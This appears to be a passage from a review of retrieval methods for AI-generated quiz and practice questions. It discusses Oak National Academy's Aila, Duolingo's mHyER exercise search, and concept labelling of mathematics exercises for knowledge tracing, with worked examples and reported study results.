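Aila searches for whole lessons, but each stored lesson includes a starter quiz on what pupils should already know and an exit quiz on what the lesson taught. A model anchored to an Oak lesson should therefore receive teacher-written questions along with the rest of the lesson.

Oak's documents do not describe searching for individual questions or copying stored questions into a new quiz. The instructions for the program code, Oak National Academy's *Oak AI Lesson Assistant* (2024), mention only "lesson-related tables" for retrieval. Oak updates Aila often, so the current version may do more. Oak also has a plugin that lets other AI assistants retrieve its material, including quiz questions, but Oak does not endorse what those assistants write.

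Booth, head of design and technology at Oak National Academy, quotes a colleague, John, as saying that Oak's AI tools were "trying to regenerate these questions to the same quality as the human teachers". Oak has also suggested fine-tuning a model on its human-written questions, much as the KT4EQG researchers trained theirs on labelled exercises.

A starter quiz covers what comes before the lesson's topic, so it could mislead the model in the same way as the textbook passage on equal denominators. Oak stores the two quizzes separately, so the software can avoid this mistake.

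Checked questions would be especially useful in mathematics. In *The pedagogical thinking behind Aila, our AI lesson planning tool*, Clark (2024) writes that language models struggle with the subject because its answers must be completely correct, whereas the wording of an answer in English or geography can vary. Oak was working on extra steps for mathematics, starting with quiz questions, but Clark does not say what they were or how many answers had been wrong. Oak National Academy's *Aila FAQs* (2026) still lists science, technology, engineering and mathematics among the subjects Oak is improving.

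Oak has published no comparison of Aila's quizzes with and without retrieved questions, in mathematics or any other subject.

### What Oak measured instead

In a March 2025 paper, Clark and colleagues tested an AI judge, using GPT-4o to score 4,985 Aila lessons on 24 criteria, including whether answers are factual and whether the exit quiz tests the lesson's key points. None of the criteria covers whether a question can be solved or has exactly one answer.

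The paper reports detailed results for only one criterion, the quality of the distractors. Teachers also scored quiz questions and explained their scores. Their most common complaint was that the distractors had the opposite sentiment to the correct answer. One question asked for a positive impact of multinational companies in the food industry, and only the correct option, creating jobs, was positive. In other questions, the correct option had a different grammatical structure from the distractors or repeated words from the stem.

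One of the weaker questions gives the probability of an event as 0.5 and asks for the probability of the opposite event. The answer is also 0.5, so a pupil who just repeats the number gets it right. If the question gave 0.3, the same pupil would answer 0.3 instead of 0.7, and the teacher would see the mistake.

The judge was much stricter than the teachers. On a scale of 1 to 5, it gave the same score as the teacher to 19 per cent of 313 questions. This rose to 27 per cent after the researchers added the teachers' criteria and some examples to its prompt. Even then, teachers had given the lowest score to only 22 per cent of the questions that the judge scored lowest. Clark and colleagues prefer a strict judge because it is more likely to flag problems. But if most of the problems it flags aren't real, teachers still have a lot of rechecking to do. The researchers also seem to have tested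 the new criteria on the same questions they came from, so the improvement may be smaller on other questions.

The paper does not report separate scores for the 2,249 lessons that teachers created and the 2,736 that Aila wrote in one go, without a teacher's input or anchoring. Those scores could have supported a comparison of retrieval methods, although any difference could also have come from the teachers' edits. Clark and colleagues leave a comparison of ways to use retrieval for future work.

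### Four uses of a retrieved question

After finding a question in the bank, software can serve it unchanged, alter it, show it to a model as an example, or check a new question against it. The table shows how each use is likely to affect the three failures.

| Use | Misaligned focus | Wrong key | Unsolvable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve unchanged | Remains if the search finds the wrong concept | Only if the bank has the error | Only if the bank has the error |
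| Alter | Less likely, but a change can shift the focus | Possible after any change | Possible after any change |
| Show as an example | Less likely | Remains | Remains |
| Check a new question against it | Detectable if the bank's labels are right | Detectable only for near-copies | Rarely detectable |

A question keeps its response data only if it is served unchanged. If 500 earlier students answered it, their data on difficulty and discrimination still apply, at least for similar students. The question can still be unsuitable, like the practice-exam questions that were too hard for most students in the 91-class study. The main risk of this approach is that the search returns the wrong exercise.

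An example question shows a model the level, the format and, if well chosen, the limits of a concept. Aila's standard prompt includes such examples even when the teacher has not chosen an Oak lesson. Clark describes a good question about the periodic table and a bad one with "an old wooden table" among its options. But the model still has to work out the answer to its own question, so a correct example does little to prevent a wrong answer key. The model may also copy faults from a bad example.

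None of the Oak documents describes checking a new question against the bank, though this could help catch the failure that is hardest to notice, a question that tests the wrong concept. Suppose a model has written 1/7 + 3/7 to test unlike denominators. A search of the bank might find 2/9 + 5/9 as the closest match, labelled "equal denominators". The mismatch between that label and the intended concept would reveal the error.

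The same search would be much less useful for finding a missing condition. The question about Mia's pens and notebooks is worded almost the same with or without the sentence about her buying seven items, so the two versions probably have similar embeddings. A model that compares them line by line might detect the missing sentence, but only if the bank contains such a close match.

### Changing one number in an equation

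Suppose a bank contains the question "Solve 3x + 5 = 20", with the options 5, 12 and 15. Subtracting 5 from both sides gives 3x = 15, and dividing by 3 gives x = 5. A pupil who forgets to divide will choose 15, and one who subtracts the 3 instead of dividing by it will choose 12.

To make a new exercise, a model changes the 3 in 3x + 5 = 20 to a 4. Now 4x = 15, so x = 3.75. If the model keeps the old options, none of them is correct. The keyed answer, 5, is wrong because 4 × 5 + 5 is 25, not 20. The distractor 12 no longer matches the mistake of subtracting the coefficient from 15 instead of dividing by it, which now gives 11.

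Replacing the 5 with 3.75 corrects the key, but the question may no longer suit the learners. If they are just starting on equations and have only seen whole-number answers, they may understand the algebra but get 15 ÷ 4 wrong. The software would then lower its estimate of their algebra when the mistake was in division.

Changing one digit can also leave a word problem with no valid answer. If notebooks cost £3 each, delivery costs £5 and the order comes to £20, the customer bought 5 notebooks. If the price is changed to £4, the answer becomes 3.75 notebooks.

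Choosing the answer first is safer. For an equation of the form ax + b = c, the program picks a, b and x, and then calculates c. With a = 4, b = 5 and x = 5, the new equation is 4x + 5 = 25. The two mistakes now give 20 and 16, which become the new distractors. Changing only the coefficient is much riskier, because with 5 and 20 fixed, only 3 and 5 among the coefficients from 2 to 9 give a whole-number answer.

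This method requires the bank to store the reason for each distractor as well as its value, and it works only for changes that a program can calculate. Aila lets teachers ask for a harder version or a different reading level, and no formula can confirm that a reworded question still tests the same thing.

New answer options can also spoil a question, even when its stem and correct answer stay the same. *BenchMarker* examined MMLU-Pro, which revises a widely used test for language models and includes distractors written by a model. The new distractors made the test harder, as intended, but some were implausible, and some questions ended up with more than one correct answer.

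### How reliable are existing banks?

All four uses assume that the stored questions are sound, but they may not be. In February 2026, BenchMarker audited 12 sets of multiple-choice questions for testing language models. Its AI judge found that every question in one set, HellaSwag, broke at least two of the 19 rules for writing good questions. In a separate survey of 39 such datasets, 23 per cent reported no quality control.

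A HellaSwag question can break the audit's rules and still have a correct key, because many of the rules concern clarity or clues. HellaSwag also consists of model-generated material that was never meant for pupils. The audit found fewer problems in questions from real exams, so a bank like Oak's should have fewer problems than HellaSwag.

However, GPT-5 is not reliable enough as a judge to certify such a bank. On 4,123 decisions about questions from higher-education exams, it matched human reviewers' decisions 87 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for a program that never reported a flaw.

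The audit also found that 47 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA appear online. Students can look up the answers to such questions, which would inflate their mastery estimates. A published question is also harder to check with a language model, because the answer key may be in the model's training data, and the model could then reproduce a wrong answer instead of catching the error.

Copying a sound question into a database can also corrupt it. *Just Read the Question*, by Khan, Li and colleagues, describes problems in public educational datasets that other researchers had scraped from the web. Many entries contain only "TIMEOUT_ISSUE" instead of a question. Another entry mentions throwing a dice twice and continues, "there are points and 5 5 is the number of chances?" The original may have asked for the chance of two fives, but nobody can answer the stored version.

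Khan and colleagues had a similar problem in their own study, which used mathematics questions from Eedi, a learning platform whose public dataset stores questions as images. Software that converted the images to text got some formulas wrong, sometimes put parts of a question in the wrong order, and lost any diagrams.

Student data would not reveal this damage, because pupils answered the original questions. A question's difficulty and discrimination can look normal even if the stored version cannot be solved, so someone has to check the version that the software will retrieve. Oak may face a similar problem, because the lesson data that Aila searches are text only. A question about the angles in a diagram would be useless without the diagram.

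A bank also needs the right to use its questions. *Row over claim Oak used copyrighted content to build AI tool* (Kenney, 2026) reports that the Publishers' Association wants Oak to suspend its AI tool, Aila. The association claims that Oak developed Aila using material that publishers had provided during the pandemic, and did so without their permission. Oak replies that the association has not identified any specific material. The demand also covers "any content derived from" the publishers' material, so altering a disputed question might not settle the matter.

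### The evidence for drawing on a bank

Clark and colleagues cite a rise in accuracy from 67 to 92 per cent when a model can retrieve from a high-quality collection. These figures come from a 2024 government report on a proof of concept for feedback and teaching resources, not from a test of Aila's quizzes.

The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports a randomised trial that tested Aila only as a whole. Primary teachers either used or avoided it for ten weeks in autumn 2025. The comparison group could use other AI tools but was asked not to look for new resources on Oak's website. Teachers with Aila spent about 49 minutes less per week on preparation, and independent teachers judged the Aila group's resources to be no worse.

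The result is reassuring about Aila, but the trial cannot separate the effect of retrieval from the effects of Aila's prompt and the teachers' corrections. Teachers in the Aila group also used the tool for only about 7 per cent of their lessons in an average week.

Two studies from earlier sections come closer to a direct test. In Ariyarathne and colleagues' study, sample problems in the prompt helped the trained Llama-2 write more solvable problems. A gain this large would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. But the samples made up for only part of what the model had lost in training. The McGill experiment also found some benefit from retrieved examples, but these came from textbooks and tutorials as well as practice problems.

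This is weak evidence that examples help, and it does not show whether they reduce the number of wrong keys. To test that directly, researchers could give a model the same requests with and without bank questions, then have teachers answer the generated questions without seeing the keys. If retrieving bank questions cut the rate of wrong keys from 6 to 2 per cent, a test with about 370 questions per method would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Oak's 4,985 lessons contain far more questions than that, but teachers would still have to answer the ones used in the test.

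## Duolingo: why a learner's request does not find the right exercise

Aila's search is fairly easy because the teacher types a lesson title and the stored lessons also have titles. A single exercise usually has no title. A learner who asks a language app for "past tense" might be best served by "She walked to the station", which contains neither word. Xu, Monroe and Bicknell (2024), in *Large Language Model Augmented Exercise Retrieval for Personalized Language Learning*, studied this problem with data from Duolingo, a language-learning app. They wanted learners to type any request in ordinary words and get suitable exercises from a fixed catalogue.

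Each exercise asks the learner to translate a sentence into the language they are studying, and is stored with one correct translation. Requests can name a topic ("words about animals"), a point of grammar ("irregular plurals"), or a feature of a culture, such as slang. They can also be about the learning itself, such as "words that are hard to spell".

Developers usually train a search model on many requests paired with the right results. Xu and colleagues had no such pairs, so their method had to work without them. An app would collect such pairs slowly, because each learner sees only a few exercises per request.

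### Sentences about grammar and sentences that use it

Suppose the catalogue contains three exercises and a learner asks for "past tense". To keep the arithmetic short, each text gets only three numbers, which measure how much it is about grammar, past events and present habits. The request gets (3, 1, 0).

| Exercise | Numbers | Similarity to the request | Similarity to past-tense sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
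| "The past tense is difficult." | (3, 0, 1) | 0.90 | 0 |
| "She walked to the station." | (0, 3, 1) | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| "He walks to the station every day." | (0, 1, 3) | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Searching with the learner's request returns the first exercise, which is about the past tense but practises the present. The search in the last column instead uses ordinary sentences such as "We visited my aunt", at (0, 1, 0), and the right exercise comes first.

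Xu and colleagues call this semantic gap a "referential similarity gap". When they plotted the embeddings of real requests and exercises, the requests clustered in a region of "language about language", near sentences that mention words, verbs or adjectives. A direct search for "subject verb agreement" returned "Correct the underlined words" and "That's a transitive verb", and one for "second person" returned "It's secondhand".

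Direct search can find a suitable sentence by luck. Xu and colleagues give "I explained the new words to him" as a poor match for "past tense verbs", but it happens to be in the past tense. Some other results also seem better than Xu and colleagues suggest. For example, they criticise "I like playing sports" as too literal a match for "sports", but a beginner might be happy with it.

They expect a similar gap in other subjects. A student might ask for "right angles" when the exercise says "Compute the length of the hypotenuse of this triangle".

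### Searching with invented exercises

Xu and colleagues' system, mHyER (multilingual Hypothetical Exercise Retriever), has a language model write the kind of exercise the learner wants and then looks for real ones like it. For each request, it takes four steps:

1. GPT-4 receives the request and a description of the app's exercises, and writes ten new ones. The prompt contains no examples of requests with suitable exercises.
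2. An embedding model embeds each draft.
3. The software averages the ten embeddings.
4. It returns the stored exercises with the highest cosine similarity to the average.

For "past tense", the drafts included "They went to the concert last night" and "We didn't have any coffee this morning". Averaging the drafts should help because they share a tense but have different topics, so the topics partly cancel out. It doesn't always work. For "subject verb agreement", the top three results were "The dogs are in the garden", "They grow flowers in the garden" and "The children are playing in the garden". All three practise plural verbs, but the search evidently matched on gardens as well.

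Xu and colleagues further trained existing embedding models on about 40,000 Duolingo exercises from four courses, so that a sentence and its translation would lie close together and unrelated sentences far apart. This lets the software search in either language. The training data contain no learner requests, so the model can't learn from them what a request such as "past tense" means, and GPT-4 has to supply that meaning.

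Searching with an invented text comes from HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings), which Gao, Ma and colleagues designed for general search in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (2022). They acknowledge that the invented document may contain false details, but expect many of these to disappear because an embedding compresses a text heavily. The user also sees only real documents.

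If GPT-4 drafted an exercise with an error, such as "Yesterday she goed to the market", the learner would never see it, and the search could still find a correct past-tense exercise with its stored translation. But if the draft covered the wrong concept, the search would return real exercises on that concept.

### What learners thought of the results

Xu and colleagues collected 61 requests from Duolingo learners and asked each learner to rate 15 exercises as relevant or irrelevant. Five were mHyER's top results, and the rest came at random, five from the next 50 results and five from the 500 after that. The learners rated 64 per cent of the first group as relevant, 50 per cent of the second and 34 per cent of the third.

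Relevance falls with rank, as it should, but more than a third of the top results were not relevant. The 34 per cent is surprisingly high for exercises so far down the list. It implies about 170 relevant exercises per request among those 500, so many requests were probably broad, such as requests for the past tense, which is common in any catalogue. The learners did not rate a random sample of the whole catalogue or the top five from a direct search, so it is unclear how much of the 64 per cent is due to the drafts.

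Xu and colleagues compared how well different methods sort the 915 rated exercises. Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that a relevant exercise scores higher than an irrelevant one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. When the search used the learner's own language, seven direct-search models scored between 46 and 61 per cent, while versions of mHyER scored 67 to 68. Xu and colleagues highlight gains of 37 and 40 per cent over two models that mHyER can start from. Those comparisons show what the method adds, but a developer would compare mHyER with the best direct search, over which it gains about 12 per cent.

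All 915 exercises in the test had ranked among mHyER's top 555 for some request. The test therefore excludes any exercise that only a direct search would have found, and this could favour mHyER.

### What the drafts and the training each add

Xu and colleagues ran a larger test on Tatoeba, a public database of sentences and translations. Many of its sentences have tags such as "animals" or "idiomatic expression", and the researchers treated each tag as a request. The English part has 139 tags and 89,392 sentences. The table shows the results for one embedding model, mContriever, with and without each component.

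| Method | AUC | Correctly tagged among the first 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 57% | 1.0 |
| Training only | 67% | 1.4 |
| Drafts only | 68% | 3.6 |
| Both (mHyER) | 73% | 3.9 |

Even 3.9 out of 15 looks poor, and the best direct search in the study found 2.5. The true figures are probably higher for every method, because many Tatoeba sentences lack tags that would suit them.

The drafts alone account for about nine tenths of the improvement in the first 15 results. Training improves the ranking of the whole catalogue almost as much as the drafts do, but it barely changes the top results, because the request still matches sentences about grammar. Training matters more when the search is in the language being learned. When Spanish drafts based on English speakers' requests were used to search Spanish sentences, adding training raised the number of correct results from 3.3 to 4.4.

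Xu and colleagues also report, with some surprise, that training on Duolingo's exercises worked better than training on Tatoeba's own sentences. It gave a higher AUC, but for the model they tested with both training sets, it gave a slightly lower share of correct results in the first 15.

*Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025), a study of search for fact-checking, suggests that HyDE's drafts may work partly because the model's training data contained the answer. For one set of claims, HyDE with a small Mistral model found 51 per cent of the evidence when its drafts matched known evidence and 34 per cent when they did not. The matching claims may simply have been easier. Still, GPT-4 may have been trained on Tatoeba's public sentences, and a draft that reproduces a stored sentence will find it at once. GPT-4 would not have that advantage with private exercises.

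### When the draft misses the concept

Some drafts in Xu and colleagues' own examples stray from the request. One draft for "past tense" is "He had never seen such a beautiful sunset", which is in the past perfect, a harder form that a beginner may not have met. For "idiomatic syntax", GPT-4 wrote the idioms "It's raining cats and dogs!" and "Keep your chin up!". Syntax is the way words combine into sentences, so a learner who wanted to practise natural word order would get figurative expressions instead. One stray draft among ten does little harm when the drafts are averaged, but averaging can't correct a misunderstanding that all ten share.

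*LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (Abe, Takeoka and colleagues, 2025) measured this risk in general search. In one method it tested, the model writes a made-up answer, much as in HyDE, and the software adds it to the request. With Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and a keyword search of web passages, the added text raised the score by 4.0 points out of 100 for questions the model could answer and lowered it by 1.1 for those it couldn't. With an embedding search, it lowered the score in both cases, by 8.2 and 14.1 points respectively.

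Current models know what the past tense is, so missing knowledge should matter less for common grammar than for obscure facts. Ambiguity is harder to avoid. Abe and colleagues found that the added text helped with the popular meaning of a request but not with less popular ones. The word "present", for example, could mean a tense or a gift. If all ten drafts are about gifts, a learner who wanted the tense gets gift vocabulary instead. If five are about gifts and five about the tense, their average lies between the two meanings, and the closest exercise might be "I am wrapping a present". Gao and colleagues state that averaging assumes a request has only one meaning. An app could show both interpretations and let the learner choose.

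### When the catalogue has no match

A beginners' course may have no sentences in the past perfect, and mHyER would still return something close to the request, probably in the simple past. Xu and colleagues suggest returning only exercises that score above a threshold, but their results give little reason to trust one. The best threshold classified 64 per cent of the rated exercises correctly, compared with 51 per cent for calling every exercise irrelevant. They also chose that threshold using the same ratings they tested it on.

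A language model could check the results instead. *Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that runs an ordinary search and has a model label each of the top 20 documents relevant or irrelevant. The system then averages the request's embedding with those of the relevant documents and searches again with the result. On seven specialised collections, it scored an average of 47.0 out of 100, compared with 41.7 for HyDE. It was also 3.8 times as fast, because the model writes one symbol per document instead of drafts.

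If the model rejects all 20 documents, the system falls back on another search method. A learning app could tell the learner that it has nothing suitable. The model would help because it can recognise "I explained the new words to him" as past tense, whatever the reason the search found it. But the first search still has to find at least one good example, which the semantic gap makes difficult.

### Moving the work out of the request

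mHyER also needs GPT-4 to write ten sentences before it can search. Models have become much cheaper since 2024, and an app could save the drafts for common requests such as "past tense". Unusual requests would still make learners wait.

*Bridging the Question-Answer Gap in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Vake, Vičič and Tošić, 2026) describes a system, HyPE, that reverses the procedure. A model writes likely requests for every stored text in advance, and HyPE compares each new request with those. For "She walked to the station", the model might write "past tense", "regular verbs" and "getting around town". A catalogue of 40,000 exercises would need 40,000 model calls at the start and none for later requests.

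On six general datasets, HyPE raised the share of relevant results by about 20 percentage points over direct search and also outperformed HyDE, but none of these datasets contains exercises. A bad draft in mHyER spoils one search, while an exercise stored with a wrong request would keep appearing for the wrong learners. However, a teacher can inspect and correct stored requests before anyone uses them.

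Another option is to train the embedding model on the relation between a description and its examples. Ravfogel, Pyatkin and colleagues (2023), in *Description-Based Text Similarity*, found the same problem when searching Wikipedia. A search for "an architect designing a building" tends to return general statements about architects rather than a sentence about Frank Lloyd Wright designing Fallingwater. They had GPT-3 write correct and misleading descriptions of about 166,000 sentences, then trained a model to distinguish the correct descriptions from the misleading ones. Crowdworkers judged an average of 3.89 of its top five results suitable, compared with 1.61 to 2.2 for four other methods. Searching with this model doesn't require a language model to generate text. It can still miss part of a description. For "the debut novel of a French author", it returned later novels by French authors.

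For grammar, an app may not need to search by meaning, since software can label each sentence with the grammatical forms it contains. *GrammarTagger* (2021) describes such a program for English and Chinese, trained on only a couple of hundred sentences. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of forms it finds, was about 0.6 out of 1. This is too low to rely on, but newer models could probably do better. Labels would work well for a request like "past tense" but badly for "how to order food at a restaurant", so an app that accepts any request would still need another kind of search.

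### Does the method hold up?

None of these later studies repeats the Duolingo experiment, and the evidence on HyDE itself is mixed. Gao and colleagues found large gains. On one set of web searches, HyDE raised the score of the embedding model Contriever from 44.5 to 61.3, and larger language models gave larger gains. Jedidi and colleagues used the same embedding model with a smaller language model. HyDE raised the score from 34.9 to 41.7 on their seven specialised collections, but plain keyword search scored 42.2.

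BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Vec-Gen*, got the opposite result. With the open model Qwen3-8B, HyDE scored 15.9 on a standard set of retrieval tasks, while direct embedding scored 42.7. Their method, which trains the model to produce an embedding of its likely response without writing the response out, scored 43.3. This is hardly better than direct embedding, though the method helped much more on searches that require reasoning.

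These results suggest that drafts should help most when a request looks very different from the text the user wants, and that they are not a general improvement to search. "Past tense" is an extreme case of that difference. A developer would still have to compare drafts with direct search using a current embedding model, because the direct-search models in the Duolingo study were small even by 2024 standards.

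Learners could be given the drafts instead of the exercises they retrieve. GPT-4's past-tense sentences mostly matched the request, whereas learners rejected more than a third of the top five exercises mHyER retrieved. But the catalogue's exercises come with a stored translation and are at a suitable level. One of the drafts for ordering food, "Does this dish contain any nuts?", could be too hard for someone in their first week. Xu and colleagues did not ask learners to rate the drafts, so it is unclear how much relevance learners lose by getting catalogue exercises instead.

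Gao and colleagues recommend HyDE mainly for new search systems, which have no record of what users wanted. As the record grows, developers can train a search model on it and use the drafts only for rare requests. Xu and colleagues also propose learning from users' feedback, but they write that how to do this with little feedback is an open question.

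## Matching mathematics questions by concept instead of wording

Two exercises can share a label and still test different things. *GenAL*, a 2025 paper by Lv, Liu and colleagues on recommending exercises, gives an example of two exercises labeled "linear functions". In one, students write the equation of a linear function, y = kx + b. In the other, they find the distance from the origin to the line through A(0, 3) and B(−4, 0).

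The distance from the origin to the line through A and B is 2.4. The line is y = 0.75x + 3, or 3x − 4y + 12 = 0, and the formula for the distance from a point to a line gives 12/√(3² + 4²) = 12/5. Students can also find the distance without using linear functions. The origin, A and B form a right-angled triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 and an area of 6, so the triangle's height above its longest side is 2 × 6/5 = 2.4.

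If software treats the two exercises as interchangeable, a student who understands linear functions but has never learned the distance formula may fail the second one, and the software will wrongly lower its estimate of how well the student knows linear functions. Matching exercises by wording is no more reliable than matching them by label. A third exercise could give the same line and the same two points but ask for k. Its wording would be almost identical to that of the distance exercise, but solving it would require no knowledge of distances.

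In GenAL, a language model reads the text of the candidate exercises before it recommends one, so it could detect the difference. But the software only gives it exercises labelled with the current concept or a direct prerequisite.

### A probability course with hand-written rules

An early attempt to search by concept used 635 problems from an undergraduate probability course. Su, Yekkehkhany and colleagues (2020), in *Prob2Vec*, argue that a problem often contains traces of the concepts it needs without naming them. A professor and two teaching assistants wrote rules to find these traces for 96 concepts. A factorial sign in a formula, for example, can indicate "n choose k", the number of ways to pick k things from n.

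Prob2Vec gives each concept an embedding based on which other concepts occur in the same problems. A problem's embedding is the average of its concepts' embeddings, each divided by how often that concept occurs in the bank. The division stops very common concepts from dominating the result.

To test the system, teaching assistants chose sets of three problems and decided which of the other two was more similar to the first. All three problems in a set came from the same course module, so a shared topic could not reveal the answer. Prob2Vec matched the assistants' choice on 62 of 64 sets. The best method based on wording matched 48, and guessing would give 32. When the concept labels came from an expert instead of from the rules, the system matched all 64. The test is small, though, and embeddings of wording have improved greatly since 2020.

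Su and colleagues used comparisons because people find it hard to give consistent similarity scores across many problems. Some of their rules worked better than others. The rule for "event" missed 36 per cent of the problems that involve that concept, probably because events in probability have no symbol as distinctive as the factorial sign. Another course would need a new set of rules.

### Solving a question before labelling it

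Language models can replace the rules. Ozyurt, Feuerriegel and Sachan (2024), in *Automated Knowledge Concept Annotation and Question Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing*, had GPT-4o label the 7,652 exercises in XES3G5M, one of the datasets from the KT4EQG simulation. Their method became part of ExRec, a recommender that Ozyurt, Almaci and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Exercise Recommendation with Semantically-Grounded Knowledge Tracing*, published in July 2025. The labelling takes three steps:

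1. GPT-4o receives an exercise with its correct answer and writes a solution in steps.
2. It lists the concepts that the exercise and the solution require.
3. It matches each step of the solution with the concepts used there.

A solution can reveal concepts that are not obvious from a question's wording. One exercise is to calculate 65 × 34 + 65 × 45 + 79 × 35. Because 34 + 45 = 79, the first two terms add up to 65 × 79, and the whole sum is 79 × (65 + 35), or 7,900. Changing the second 65 to 67 would remove this shortcut, though the exercise would look almost the same. GPT-4o labelled the original exercise only with addition and multiplication without a solution, but also with factoring out a common factor, simplifying expressions and the distributive property when given one.

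Under ExRec's first prompt, GPT-4o must also add an error marker if its own result differs from the stored answer. This could reveal wrong answers in the bank without a separate prompt, but Ozyurt and colleagues do not report how many exercises GPT-4o flagged. The check is weaker than having the model solve the exercise blind, because it sees the stored answer first and may adjust its solution to match.

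In the 2024 study, seven experts compared three sets of labels for 100 exercises without knowing where each set came from. They chose GPT-4o's labels 56 per cent of the time, those of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, 39 per cent, and the dataset's own labels 5 per cent. This is strong support for the models, although the dataset was translated from Chinese and stiff translation may have counted against its labels. All seven experts chose the same set for only ten exercises.

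There is less evidence that the written solutions improve the labels. GPT-4o's labels with a solution were rated better than its labels without one in 87 per cent of comparisons on this dataset, but the rater was another language model, Llama-3.1-405B. The ExRec paper attributes this preference to "annotators", which suggests that people made the comparisons.

Experts may also prefer a fuller list of concepts that is less useful for choosing a quiz question. The dataset's own label for the sum above, "Extracting common factors of integer multiplication (ordinary type)", is clumsy but names the one skill the exercise is meant to practise. GPT-4o's five labels include addition, which thousands of other exercises also need, and none is marked as the target concept.

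### The price of labels, and their consistency

Labelling questions by hand takes so much work that many collections are left unlabelled. Wei, Carvalho and Stamper report in *KCluster* that nearly 60 per cent of the 4,639 datasets in DataShop, a large repository of educational data, have no concept labels beyond two default schemes meant as benchmarks. If an expert needed two minutes per question, labelling a bank of a million questions would take about 33,000 hours, or some 19 years of full-time work.

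Labelling the 7,652 exercises for ExRec with GPT-4o cost about 50 dollars. At that rate, labelling a million questions would cost about 6,500 dollars, and models have become much cheaper since. Checking the labels now costs more than producing them.

Models don't automatically label concepts consistently, however. In the 2024 study, GPT-4o produced 8,378 different labels, more than there were exercises. For ExRec, Ozyurt and colleagues told it to follow the Common Core, a set of American school standards, and to explain why each concept was relevant. The number of different labels fell to 5,139, and the number of groups of similar labels fell from 2,024 to 1,377. The researchers credit the new instructions with making the labels more consistent, but part of the drop may be because most exercises now had three labels instead of four or five.

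Smaller models have the same problem. Wei and colleagues asked Phi-2, a small open model from Microsoft, for the key concept in each of 10,701 school science and humanities questions. It produced 549 labels where experts had used 99. In a course on e-learning design, it used the labels "redundancy", "redundancy principle" and "the redundancy principle" for questions that experts had grouped under one concept. A tutor that keeps one mastery estimate per label would track these as three skills, with only part of the evidence for each.

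### Pulling questions towards their concepts

Inconsistent labels also interfere with training a search model. Ozyurt and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model that predates ChatGPT by several years, to place exercises, solution steps and concept labels in one embedding space. As with KT4EQG's verifier, training pulls each exercise towards its own concepts and pushes it away from others, a method called contrastive training. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss. For an exercise q and one of its labels c, it is

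loss = −log( exp(s(q, c)/τ) / [exp(s(q, c)/τ) + Σ exp(s(q, c′)/τ)] )

Here s is cosine similarity, and the sum Σ runs over labels c′ that belong to other exercises. The constant τ is 0.1, and a smaller value would make differences in similarity affect the loss more. The loss is near zero when the exercise is much more similar to its own label than to any of the others.

Suppose an exercise has a similarity of 0.8 to its own label, "understanding of addition", and 0.2 to another exercise's label, "area of a circle". The fraction is then exp(8) / [exp(8) + exp(2)], or 0.998, and the loss is 0.002. Now suppose we add a third label from elsewhere in the bank, "ability to perform addition", which also has a similarity of 0.8 to the exercise. The fraction falls to about one half and the loss rises to 0.69. Training will then reduce the loss by pushing the exercise away from the third label, even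 though that label also describes it well.

Such a label is called a false negative because training treats a correct label as wrong. The remedy is to group labels with similar meanings before training. The loss for an exercise paired with "understanding of addition" then leaves out every other label in that group, and in the example the loss returns to 0.002. In the 2024 study, grouping the labels improved predictions of students' answers about as much as training on the solution steps did, and using both worked best.

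The grouping can go wrong too, because it relies on a general-purpose embedding of the labels' wording. "Adding fractions with equal denominators" and "adding fractions with unequal denominators" differ by two letters. If they were grouped together, nothing in the training would separate 1/7 + 3/7 from 1/2 + 1/3, and the search would make the same mistake as the generator that wrote the sevenths question.

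Another weakness is that the loss gives every label of an exercise equal weight. One exercise describes an 18-kilometre route over a bridge, with equal stretches uphill, on the level and downhill at 2, 3 and 6 kilometres per hour, and asks for the average speed. The trip takes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 hours, so the answer is 3 kilometres per hour. GPT-4o labelled the exercise with the relationship between speed, distance and time, average speed, division, and addition. The loss therefore draws it towards "division" as strongly as towards "average speed", and a student who needs practice in division might be given this exercise. Giving common concepts less weight, as Prob2Vec does, would help here.

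### Better retrieval and better prediction

Ozyurt and colleagues tested retrieval by taking one label from each group, searching with it, and fetching as many exercises as the group contains. Before the contrastive training, 23 per cent of the results belonged to the right group. Afterwards, 89 per cent did. (The paper reports these as F1 scores of 0.2305 and 0.8865, but when a search returns exactly as many results as there are right answers, F1 is simply the share that are right.)

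The improvement is large, but it was measured against GPT-4o's labels, and the paper mentions no exercises held back from training. If GPT-4o mislabelled an exercise, a search that returned it under the wrong concept would count as a success. The software also does not need an embedding to find exercises that already have labels, because it could look up the labels in a table and score 100 per cent.

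The trained embedding should be more useful for new exercises. It needs only the text and a worked solution, so an instructor could add an exercise without first having a model label it. The retrieval test does not cover new exercises. Researchers could test this by holding back some exercises and having teachers judge whether the ones retrieved practise the requested concept.

The evidence on predicting students' answers is better, because the answers are real. The 2024 study added its embeddings to 15 knowledge tracing methods and used AUC, the measure from the Duolingo study, to score how well each method separates right answers from wrong ones. All 15 methods improved on both datasets. On XES3G5M, the best score rose from 82.2 to 83.0 per cent, and the weakest method gained almost six points. On the second dataset, from Eedi, the best score rose from 75.2 to 79.0 per cent, but no other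 method scored above 75.7.

Better predictions do not prove that an embedding is better for retrieval. It may help to predict answers because it reflects an exercise's length or difficulty, neither of which identifies the concept being practised. Prediction and retrieval can even conflict. ExRec keeps its embeddings fixed while the knowledge tracing model trains, so that exercises and concepts stay in the same space. This lowered AUC from 82.1 to 81.3 per cent, and further training raised it to 81.7.

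In some versions of ExRec, the recommender outputs a point in the shared space, and the software serves the exercise closest to it. Unlike in the Duolingo study, no model has to turn a typed request such as "past tense" or "linear functions" into invented exercises. But these versions still depend on the embedding to put the right exercise near that point.

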